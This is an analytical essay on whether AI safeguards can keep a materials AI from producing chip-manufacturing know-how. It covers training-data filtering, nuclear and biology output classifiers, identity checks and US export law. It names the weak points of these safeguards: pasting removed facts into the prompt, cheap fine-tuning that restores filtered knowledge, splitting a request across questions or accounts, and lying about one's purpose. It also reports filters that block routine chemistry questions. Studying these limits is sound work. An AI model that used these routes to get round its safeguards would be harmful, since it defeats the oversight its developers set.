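The evidence for this explanation is thin. One of the two collections had 21 sets of viral measurements on fitness and six on stability, and the other had 31 and five. The sets also covered different proteins, so some of the difference may come from which proteins were in each group. Another test fits the explanation less well, because filtering made the largest model 2.8 percentage points less precise at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds. Folding is governed by physics, so this score should not have changed if physics transferred perfectly.

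Even so, the pattern agrees with the experiments that left chemical elements out of the training data. Models in those experiments could predict the energies of compounds containing most of the missing elements from the energies of compounds containing similar elements. Dielectric constants and band gaps are like protein stability because the same physical laws determine them in every material, while a recipe's yield on one factory's machines is more like viral fitness. If the comparison holds, filtering the training data could remove process know-how but would leave much of a model's ability to predict the properties of chip materials.

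Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered protein model further, using only measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved. The extra training closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, or 33% on a separate collection of viral measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. But a solar company that trained a filtered materials AI on its own oxide films might similarly make it better at transistor insulators without using any chip data.

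Medicine seems easier to remove because so much of it consists of facts, such as drug names and disease symptoms. A system can't derive these by reasoning, just as it can't derive the vocabulary in Drexler's argument. Some medicine does follow from biology. For example, a person who understands how a bacterium builds its cell wall could guess that blocking the process would kill it. The medical experiments did not test this kind of inference separately, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters would probably be bad at it anyway.

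A filter that deleted every paper on metal gates would leave the physics from which researchers first predicted their benefit. Small language models trained without medicine can't show how likely a more capable system would be to repeat that prediction. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, throughout the range they tested. But they warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. They also point out that a text can improve a forbidden ability without containing any forbidden knowledge, as a solar-cell paper on interface defects might.

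### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested what happens when a user supplies the knowledge that a filter removed. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology documents that could be relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the collection. The models did much worse on questions about the removed topics, with no visible harm to unrelated abilities.

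The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question once by itself and once with the abstract that contained the answer. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Filtering had removed facts from the models but not their ability to read a passage and use it.

Many materials AI systems, including FORUM-AI, are designed to look up information. An engineer at a chip company could also paste its process notes into the prompt and ask for improvements. A model trained without text about transistors would then have access to the missing facts, as well as what it had learned about oxide films from solar research.

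O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an AI with a search tool may offer little extra help, because a person with the same tool could find the information directly. This argument is good when the user only wants a fact, but weaker for a chip maker, who already knows the facts and wants a better film or a shorter list of experiments.

A different safeguard did stop the models from using the abstracts. It is additional training, done after the main training, that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. For chips, that subject would have to include insulators and interface defects, and a solar engineer could not use a model that couldn't process text about either.

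The same weakness could be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A similar arrangement for chips would give most laboratories a model without process know-how and let approved laboratories look up that know-how. It would not restrict access to knowledge that the model can infer.

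### How long a filter lasts

Anyone with a copy of a model can restore what a filter removed by training the model further. Maiwald and colleagues restored the protein models' lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even at 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Yet Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing this filtering would cost less than $100.

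Glarou and Jaggi combined document filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge throughout training. Their model of about a billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about 0.01% of the amount of text used in the model's original training.

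These token counts are not directly comparable because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well theirs predicted medical text. A model may learn a subject's style and vocabulary well before it can answer questions about it.

The dollar cost also leaves out the work of finding suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but note that it may not be reasonable for other kinds of data. The physics of transistors is in textbooks and journals, so a user could put it back into a model cheaply. Detailed chipmaking recipes, however, are often trade secrets that most users, other than the chip makers that own them, could not obtain. A filter on recipes would therefore last longest against people without a chip factory, who could not use the recipes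 anyway.

A developer who keeps the model on private servers can refuse to let users train it, but an open-source project such as FORUM-AI cannot.

Filtering also has to start early, since Rathi and Radford found that a filter became about ten times less effective if it started only after 40% of training. A company that already has a general model, as Google DeepMind does for its British materials laboratory, would have to train a new one from scratch to get the full benefit. This is affordable for a small property predictor but extremely expensive for a leading language model.

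### A materials AI that has never read about transistors

Suppose a developer accepts that expense and trains a new language model on text in which a token filter has hidden everything about making transistors but left research on solar cells, batteries, sensors and capacitors visible.

The filter would probably stop the tuned gate recipe, which leaving out elements or blocking materials by their properties could not. A recipe is mostly a set of facts about particular gases, metals and temperatures, and the medical experiments suggest that a model answers badly without such facts. The filter might fail on scavenging, in which a metal layer draws oxygen out of the silicon dioxide below. It could remove the published papers that describe the technique, but chemists in many fields know that some metals pull oxygen out of oxides, and a capable model might connect this with a request for a thinner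 layer. A user could also put one of the filtered papers in the prompt.

The paper on solid battery electrolytes should stay in the training data if the classifier is accurate. A keyword list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would be more likely to remove it, because "thin film", "interface" and "atomic layer deposition" would all be sensible entries on a list for chips, and many battery papers contain at least two of them. A token filter would do less harm, because it could hide a passage on electrochemical memory and leave the rest of the paper intact.

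The outcome for the treatment that removes defects from a silicon surface depends on how broadly the developer filters the training data, as it did for human physiology in the medical experiments. If the filter covers only text about transistors, the model still learns from solar papers that hydrogen repairs broken bonds, and it can propose the treatment to anyone. Extending the filter to interface defects on silicon in general would remove the subject that solar engineers most need. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the chip and solar industries need the same result.

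The insulator with a high dielectric constant would get through almost any filter that left the model useful. To filter it out, the developer would have to remove dielectric constants from the text, databases and software, and capacitor designers would then have no reason to use the system.

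## An output filter for nuclear questions, and what one for chips would face

A developer who leaves dielectric constants in a materials AI can still check each question and answer before the user sees the result. The property rule for gate insulators was a crude check of this kind, because it used only numbers. A classifier trained on examples can take the whole conversation into account. At least one already sorts questions about a physical science into harmless and sensitive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. They announced it in August 2025.

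Reactors and bombs share nuclear physics, much as solar cells and transistors share semiconductor physics. If a filter can separate the two uses of fission, perhaps another could separate the use of silicon in solar cells from its use in transistors.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the filter

Starting in April 2024, NNSA staff tried to get help with nuclear weapons from Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After about a year of testing, the agency wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier.

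Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test cases, some concerning and some harmless. It ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA to check against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of test prompts at more than 300.

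The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Since all its errors were misses, these figures also give the make-up of the test:

share of concerning prompts = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

Only about 80 of the 300 prompts would have been harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 80 right. The result is good, but it doesn't show that false alarms are as rare as they need to be in a widely used chatbot.

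Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic as an experimental monitor, and it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic's systems also summarise flagged conversations in groups, and with that extra context they correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's own staff, who were probing Claude for weaknesses and didn't know the classifier was running.

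The partnership became uncertain in 2026. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and that the Department of Energy had begun reviewing all its contracts with the company. Relations had improved by October, when Anthropic committed $150 million to the Genesis Mission, the federal programme that FORUM-AI supports, according to the company's *Partnerships*. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA seems to have published newer results for the classifier, so it is unclear whether the classifier still runs.

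### Who decides what is sensitive

The NNSA could write its list because the US government has been deciding since the 1940s which nuclear facts are sensitive. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified, including most of the physics of civilian reactors. The government interprets the law to mean that information in these areas is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government.

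Officials apply the category using classification guides, which list the items in a subject and the level of secrecy for each. For example, the fact that nuclear weapons contain plutonium is public, but the detailed design of a particular warhead is secret. The category is still in daily use. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for Secret/Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services.

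Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the filter achieves anything. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. But secrets can also be worked out from public facts. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A capable model might also work out secrets from public facts, and the filter could block those answers.

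Khlaaf's objection would be stronger for chip recipes, because many are trade secrets that a model has never seen, but weaker for new materials, because a materials AI is meant to find results that nobody has written down.

A chip filter would have no equivalent of the NNSA to support it. Export officials keep lists of controlled chip technology, but no agency can declare a dielectric constant secret from the moment someone measures it. The best judges of what would help a chip maker are employed by chip makers, and they have little reason to cooperate. Intel's engineers would not even name the metals in their first metal gates. A list of indicators specific enough to be useful would reveal to competitors which problems a company is working on. The NNSA could write a list that gave away little because one government holds all the American weapons secrets, whereas the secrets of chip manufacturing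 are divided among rival companies.

A developer might start with the industry's technology roadmaps as a substitute for classification guides, since they describe the properties that future transistors and memory will need. However, roadmaps don't show who else needs the same properties, so they can't be used to identify what is harmless. They also go out of date as designs change. For example, there would have been no reason to include hafnium oxide in a list from 1990.

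The nuclear target is also narrow. Few people have a legitimate need to design a warhead, so blocking every question about it hinders science very little. Uranium enrichment is harder to filter, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Governments therefore restrict enrichment technology as a whole. This is practical because only a few companies in the world enrich uranium. A similar restriction on thin films on silicon would affect thousands of researchers in the solar and sensor industries.

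A weapons filter can also look for signs of bad intent, but an engineer who wants a better transistor is doing an ordinary job and has no reason to sound suspicious.

### What wider filters have cost biologists and chemists

Anthropic's experience with biology gives some idea of what happens when a filter's target widens. Anthropic says the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 focused narrowly on certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, was more capable, and Anthropic's tests suggested that it could give a would-be weapon maker significant help. The company therefore launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked questions went to a less capable model instead.

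An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured how broadly the filter blocked questions, probably before Anthropic relaxed it in August. The tester gave Fable 5 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of the 120: all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. An older Claude model answered every question.

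Two of the blocked chemistry questions would be routine in a materials laboratory. One was about the phase rule, which limits how many solids, liquids and gases can exist together in a mixture. Anyone who makes alloys or ceramics may need it. The other was about infrared spectroscopy, a standard way to identify chemical bonds. Neither topic has any particular connection to weapons. With only 15 questions per subject, a result of 9 blocked is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. Even a rate of one third would be a serious nuisance to a chemist.

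In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should block, took advice from outside experts and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, this cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. Students and patients benefited most. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

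The update therefore reduced false alarms but not the loss of useful work that falls within what the filter is meant to block. A chip filter would cause the same kind of loss by stopping the solar engineers' film. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a filter could reasonably treat that work as dangerous.

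Anthropic accepts these drawbacks because a biological weapon could kill an enormous number of people. A missed chip result would do much less harm by itself, since it would usually make AI hardware only slightly better. Blocking a third of college chemistry to prevent that would be harder to justify.

### Ten thousand questions at a materials laboratory

A filter with good overall figures can still do a lot of damage to one group of researchers. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Users at a materials laboratory ask 10,000 questions, of which 200 aim at chips and 9,800 do not. The filter catches 95% of the chip questions, about the same as the nuclear classifier, and wrongly blocks 4% of the others:

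0.95 × 200 = 190 caught, 10 missed

0.04 × 9,800 = 392 harmless questions blocked

Only about a third of the 582 blocked questions were related to chips, because harmless questions are far more common. The filter still lets 96% of harmless questions through, and many laboratories might accept that rate.

A uniform false-alarm rate of 4% is unrealistic, however. A chip filter should rarely block questions about polymers or alloys, but it will often block harmless questions about oxide films and interface defects. Suppose 3,000 of the harmless questions concern films and defects, and the filter blocks 30% of those but only 1% of the other 6,800.

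| | Same false-alarm rate for all | Rate depends on subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chip questions caught | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Harmless film and defect questions blocked | 120 of 3,000 | 900 of 3,000 |
| Other harmless questions blocked | 272 of 6,800 | 68 of 6,800 |
| All harmless questions blocked | 392 | 968 |
| Share of blocked questions that aimed at chips | 33% | 16% |

Most users would find the second filter better than the first because it blocks only 1% of their questions, but it would block nearly a third of the film researchers' questions. A developer who tested the filter mainly on questions from other fields would measure a false-alarm rate near 1% and miss the problem. The nuclear test could have had a similar gap, since Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clearer examples than real conversations.

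The 30% is a guess, although the biology filter blocked more than that in college chemistry. A developer might lower the rate with better training data, as Anthropic did for biology.

### When a solar cell and a transistor need the same answer

Better training can improve a filter only so far, because some questions contain nothing that reveals their use. Suppose a solar cell engineer and a transistor engineer each ask, in the same words, for an oxide that repairs broken bonds on silicon and can be deposited below 300 °C. The correct answer is the same for both, and a filter that uses only the text can't tell the requests apart. Whatever fraction of such requests the developer chooses to block, the filter will block that same fraction of the transistor engineers' questions and of the solar engineers' questions.

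In the imaginary laboratory, suppose that 60 of the 200 chip questions are worded just as a solar engineer would word them. Even if the filter catches all the other 140, it must block 50 of these 60, or 83%, to reach 95% detection. It then also blocks 83% of the solar questions with that wording. If solar engineers ask 600 such questions, the filter blocks 500.

This limit applies to any classifier, however accurate. Anthropic has described a two-stage design for its filters, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes doubtful ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute, instead of refusing them. This would probably let the phase rule question through, because a better classifier can identify it as ordinary coursework. It would not help with the solar engineer's question, because the second classifier receives the same text as the first.

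Checking the answers does not solve the problem either. A materials AI may return a list of atomic positions and a few predicted properties without mentioning applications. In a robotic laboratory, the request may come from another program that gives only target values for κ and the band gap.

Nuclear questions can share wording too, but the overlap is usually in general physics, such as how a chain reaction works. The government has declassified much of that physics, so a nuclear filter can let it through and block only the details of a weapon. A chip filter that blocked only the details of a transistor would let the insulator and the surface treatment through.

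### Asking who the user is and what they want

If the text doesn't reveal the use, a developer could look elsewhere, most simply at the user's stated purpose, but a chip engineer can claim to work on solar cells. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes scientists who concealed their location and the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which could have been legitimate research. Anthropic could not tell whether the work was malicious, but it closed the accounts because the scientists had concealed this information and the subject was sensitive.

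A filter that judges users' purposes would let through results useful to chip makers even if every user were honest. Suppose that the filter knows every user's true purpose, blocks all 200 chip questions and lets the other 9,800 through. Suppose also that 500 of the harmless film questions produce results that a chip maker could use. Then 700 questions have compute-relevant answers, and the filter has missed 500 of them, or 71%. How much this matters depends on whether the solar engineers publish what they find.

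The history of a user's questions is harder to fake than a stated purpose. A chip engineer will sooner or later ask about upright fins or turn-on voltages, while a solar engineer will ask about silver paste and firing. Weak clues also add up. Suppose that one user in 16 works on chips, so the odds that a given user does are 1 to 15. If each question is 1.5 times as likely to come from a chip engineer as from anyone else, and the clues are independent, then after ten questions the odds are

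(1/15) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 3.8

or nearly four to one that the user works on chips. Monitoring over time could therefore catch a careless chip engineer whom no single question would give away. A careful one could spread the questions over several accounts, or take only the shared questions to the AI and work on the fins and voltages elsewhere. Real clues also tend to repeat each other, so ten questions would usually tell the developer less than this calculation suggests.

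Developers can also check who the user is. Anthropic already sells the same model with two levels of safeguards: Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 only to users in its trusted access programmes, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company tested a similar arrangement for cybersecurity on 10 challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results:

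| Level of access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified user | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Verified for defence | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Verified for simulated attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Verification made a large difference here without any change to the model. It suits cybersecurity because the harm depends on who is acting and whether they have permission. A firm hired by a bank to break into its network is providing a service, even though the same steps would be a crime if a thief took them. Anthropic can ask a firm for evidence that it does such work and restrict the firm to systems it has permission to test.

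A materials laboratory could similarly refuse accounts to chip makers and give approved solar companies full access. This would spare solar engineers nearly all the false alarms and stop a chip maker from directly asking for what it wants. But the identity check has no effect once a verified solar company publishes or sells the film. Some companies and universities work on both chips and energy, so the developer would have to verify individual projects instead of whole organisations.

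The developer would have to make approved users promise not to pass the result on to chip makers, much as export law controls recipients. Solar researchers who accepted those terms could no longer freely publish results on their best films.

### The filter and the four test results

A filter of this kind would work best on the tuned gate recipe. The recipe involves structures and steps that hardly anyone outside chip manufacturing discusses, so a classifier could catch it with few false alarms. The filter would also work when an engineer pastes a company's process notes into the prompt, a case where filtering the training data fails. It would be weakest against a request split into several questions, because one about scavenging, for example, could pass as general chemistry.

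The solid battery electrolyte should get through once the developer has tuned the filter. Before that, it might well be blocked, as the phase rule was, because battery papers share so much vocabulary with chip research. The developer would need battery researchers to report wrongly blocked questions, much as Anthropic sought advice from outside experts on biology.

The effect of releasing the treatment that removes defects from a silicon surface depends mostly on who asks for it. A filter without identity checks must release it to both solar companies and chip makers or to neither. Identity checks would allow the filter to give it to a solar company and withhold it from a chip maker, at least until the solar company published it.

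The insulator with a high dielectric constant is similar, but more kinds of user need it. Capacitor and sensor designers would also have to apply for access, and a chip maker could present itself as either, because many companies make several kinds of electronic component.

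## How export law separates chip technology from open science

The United States has restricted exports of chip technology for decades while letting its universities publish research on many of the same materials. Its export law is therefore a working example of the kind of boundary that a materials AI would need. A chip maker that poses as a sensor company to pass an AI developer's identity check deceives a private firm, but telling the same lie to buy restricted chip technology from an American supplier may be a crime.

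The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters need a licence to send certain goods, software and "technology" to certain countries. Technology here means the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), lists formulae, tables and models among the forms this information can take, so an answer from a materials AI could count.

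A written or spoken exchange with a foreign person can release technology even inside the United States, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. If a materials AI in California gives a restricted recipe to a Chinese researcher in the same building, its operator may need the same licence as it would to send the recipe to China.

### The part of a technology that makes the difference

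Many items on the control list have numerical limits. For example, the list includes organic compounds of aluminium purer than 99.999%, which covers the purest grades of trimethylaluminium, the gas engineers use to grow alumina. Solar manufacturers can use a less pure grade, so this limit roughly separates chipmaking from solar manufacturing.

Knowledge, unlike a material, has no purity to measure, so the regulations apply a different test to it. They generally restrict only "required" technology, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance. The bureau gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. The manufacturer can reach only 399 megahertz with techniques A, B and C, but can reach 400 by adding D and E. Only D and E are required technology, although the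 manufacturer uses all five.

The same test could apply to a transistor gate. Suppose officials restricted gate insulators with an equivalent oxide thickness below 0.9 nm. A chip maker starts with 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide under 2 nm of hafnium oxide with a κ of 20:

0.6 + 2 × 3.9 / 20 = 0.99 nm

It could get below the limit by replacing the hafnium oxide with a material whose κ is 30:

0.6 + 2 × 3.9 / 30 = 0.86 nm

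Or it could keep the hafnium oxide and use scavenging to remove half of the silicon dioxide:

0.3 + 2 × 3.9 / 20 = 0.69 nm

Atomic layer deposition would not be required technology, because the chip maker already used it to reach 0.99 nm. The instructions for scavenging and for making the new insulator would be required technology. The insulator instructions would qualify even though capacitor designers wanted the insulator too, because required technology can be "shared by different products".

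The test therefore protects ordinary methods that chip makers happen to use, but another industry's need for a new result is not enough to protect it.

### Why open research is exempt

The largest exemption depends on whether a result is open, regardless of what it could be used for. The regulations do not apply to unclassified technology that anyone can access without restriction, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website, or to the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research can qualify even if no journal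 accepts the paper.

The policy behind the exemption dates from the Cold War, when some officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended keeping nearly all university research open and considering restrictions only in a few grey areas. One sign of a grey area was that a technology had both civilian and military uses and involved "process or production-related techniques". In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under this directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any that it needs to control. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from industrial development and production, whose results companies usually keep to themselves.

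The panel and the directive drew the line close to process know-how, but relied on existing habits to maintain it. A materials AI could weaken this arrangement, because a public laboratory that publishes everything could use one to develop manufacturing recipes, as Singapore's Materials Data Foundry plans to do. If an American university did this as open research, the exemption would probably cover the recipes.

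A university could also lose the exemption if its solar researchers promised an AI developer that they would withhold a new film from chip makers, because the film would no longer count as fundamental research. The university could still send most unlisted technology to most countries without a licence, but it would have to check the rules before sharing the film with foreign students and partners.

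The exemption allows some kinds of review. A sponsor may check a paper for the sponsor's own confidential information, and a federally funded laboratory may have its own controls on what its scientists release. The three national laboratories behind FORUM-AI could therefore screen an AI system's results before publication. The exemption does not cover confidential information that a company supplies for the research, so an engineer could not remove the restrictions on a recipe by giving it to a university's AI.

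### Gallium oxide and diamond

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) extended the control list to two materials, gallium oxide and diamond. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The bureau restricted wafers and crystals rather than every object made of either material, and set different conditions for different forms:

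- wafers with a stack of several layers of gallium oxide or diamond grown as crystals on top
- bare wafers and uncut crystals with a resistivity above 10,000 ohm-centimetres at 20 °C, along with such wafers carrying at least one crystal layer
- the technology for making gallium oxide wafers for electronic components (the list already included the diamond equivalent)

Resistivity measures how strongly a material resists current. Radio engineers want high resistivity because a conductive wafer wastes some of the signal. Ordinary silicon wafers for processors have resistivities hundreds or thousands of times lower than the limit.

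The bureau imposed these controls because it expected gallium oxide and diamond to improve on the materials now used in microwave and high-power devices, a reason also unrelated to processors. Their band gaps are about 4.8 and 5.5 electronvolts respectively, compared with 1.1 for silicon, so devices made from them should withstand higher voltages and temperatures. Neither is likely to replace silicon in processor logic, which runs at about 1 volt. Engineers are exploring diamond as a way to cool AI chips because it conducts heat extremely well, but the bureau did not mention cooling.

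The list would therefore miss all four test results. If officials treated hafnium oxide as they treated gallium oxide, they would catch some chip materials but also wafers that sensor and capacitor researchers use. A chip maker could then switch to another oxide, as Intel's engineers, who had many candidates, could have done.

Another rule in the same part of the list covers stacked layers of compounds such as gallium nitride and gallium arsenide, which manufacturers use in LEDs and lasers as well as transistors. The rule exempts wafers with a p-type layer (one doped to conduct through holes) unless that layer lies between two n-type layers, which conduct through electrons. An LED needs only one junction between the two types, while one common type of transistor has a p-type layer between two n-type layers. The exemption therefore frees much of the LED industry from the rule without requiring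 anyone to determine a wafer's intended use.

This also shows how a structural rule can catch the wrong product. The solar cells on satellites stack several junctions of these compounds, so they contain p-type layers between n-type layers too. The exemption does not seem to cover a wafer for such a cell.

The bureau kept the diamond entry when it revised the list in September 2024, and it does not appear to have removed either material since.

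### Gate-all-around transistors

The 2022 rule also defined a gate-all-around transistor as one whose gate surrounds every channel through which current flows. In a fin transistor, the gate covers only three sides of the channel. A gate that surrounds the channel has more control over it, so the transistor leaks less current when it is off. The definition names no material, so it would still apply if chip makers replaced silicon with another material.

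The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) restricted the technology for developing or producing these transistors. Officials expect the transistors to allow "faster and more robust artificial intelligence", among other uses, so the rule partly targets compute-relevant results. The restricted technology explicitly includes process recipes, which the bureau defines as the conditions and parameters for a particular step.

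The bureau said the rule applies to process technology "exclusively" for making gate-all-around structures in integrated circuits at a wafer factory. It said the rule doesn't apply to the file that describes a chip's layout, or to a kind of flash memory that uses vertical gate-all-around transistors. A separate 2022 rule covers software specially designed for laying out chips with gate-all-around transistors.

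The word "exclusively" makes the gate-all-around rule different from the general definition of required technology. In the earlier example, an insulator with a κ of 30 counted as required even though capacitor designers wanted it. The gate-all-around rule seems to exclude a coating method that also works on solar cells or fin transistors, but it would cover a recipe for depositing the same insulator evenly in the narrow gaps between stacked silicon sheets.

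The rule therefore causes few false alarms in other sciences, but it misses results that could improve both a gate-all-around transistor and something else. An official can't apply the rule by taking a measurement, as one could with resistivity, because someone has to understand what a manufacturing step is for and whether it has any other purpose.

Exporting this technology to any country requires a licence unless an exemption applies. The bureau normally approves applications for a group of close partners and normally refuses them for China and certain other countries. It also exempts countries with equivalent controls. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the control list, still included the gate-all-around entry in June 2026.

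### The same film for two buyers

Lists of materials and structures can't cover everything a chip factory uses, so officials also restrict exports by purpose and recipient. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* expanded such controls for supercomputers and chip manufacturing. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US rules to more foreign-made goods, to make advanced chips harder to produce.

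The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for any item under the regulations, listed or not, if the exporter knows it will help develop or produce chips at an advanced chip factory in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Suppose an American company has an unpublished recipe for an oxide film. This rule would not stop the company from selling the recipe to a Chinese solar manufacturer, but it would need a licence to sell it to an advanced Chinese chip factory, and would probably not get one.

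The rule depends on what the exporter knows. In these regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. Even an exporter that really doesn't know whether a Chinese chip factory makes advanced chips needs a licence for listed chip materials, manufacturing equipment, software and technology. The bureau can also tell a company that its sales to a particular customer need a licence.

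An AI developer could copy this approach by refusing chip-specific answers to anyone whose work it can't identify. But the law is meant to keep certain technology from certain countries while supporting American leadership in the same field, which is a narrower aim than keeping a materials AI away from chips. An American chip maker can generally use a compute-relevant result at home without a licence.

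### Whether the line holds, and what it costs

Nobody can calculate how often export law fails to stop a leak, because a successful leak often leaves no record. Enforcement cases show only some of the failures. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian maker of thin-film equipment, agreed to pay $115,000 after releasing restricted technology to a Russian employee without a licence. In 2024 the chip maker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 over 74 shipments of wafers to a restricted Chinese company. It had reported the shipments itself and blamed a data-entry error. Both companies failed at ordinary checks on people and shipments, not at difficult questions of physics. An AI developer would have to carry out the same kinds of checks.

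Officials have also had trouble with definitions. Congress told the Bureau of Industry and Security to control "emerging and foundational" technologies, but in May 2022 the bureau stopped labelling new controls as one or the other, saying the distinction was hard to draw (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). That same year it acknowledged that it could be hard to tell which chip-design software was specially designed for gate-all-around transistors, partly because the details were proprietary, and it asked industry which features mattered.

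Most of the evidence on the harm done by export controls concerns foreign staff. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that American companies had difficulty hiring and keeping foreign experts on gate-all-around transistors. It therefore let existing employees from countries such as China keep their access to the technology, as long as their employers reported on it every year. For quantum technology, it expected a licence requirement for such staff to be "devastating" to progress and gave them a general authorisation instead. These are the agency's judgements rather than measurements of lost research, but it has little reason to exaggerate the harm its own rules would do.

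The official cost of the paperwork looks small. In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the burden of submitting a licence application at 29.4 minutes, which doesn't include waiting for a decision. That is manageable for a company that files a few applications a year. Google DeepMind's British laboratory is meant to make hundreds of materials a day. If an American laboratory of that kind needed a licence for 200 results a day, the applications alone would take

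200 × 29.4 / 60 = 98 hours

of work every day. Most of its results would need no licence, but someone would still have to decide which ones did.

### What a program could apply

Some of these legal devices are easier to turn into software than others.

| Device | What a program could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Compare a predicted or measured property with the limit | Choose the limit and revise it |
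| Definition of a structure | Recognise the structure in a full device design | Decide unclear cases |
| "Required" technology | Compare performance with and without a result | Find out what manufacturers can already do |
| Exemption for open research | Search for earlier publications | Decide whether to publish a new result |
| Purpose and recipient | Check accounts and look for suspicious requests | Investigate, license and punish |

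A numerical limit works best when a measurement provides most of the information an official needs. For example, the 2024 rule sets a limit for silicon enriched in isotopes with no nuclear spin, which some quantum computers need. Sellers already supply certificates of isotopic composition, so an official can check a shipment against the limit without asking what it is for. A certificate would not show whether an oxide film is meant for a solar cell or a transistor, because the same film can be used in both.

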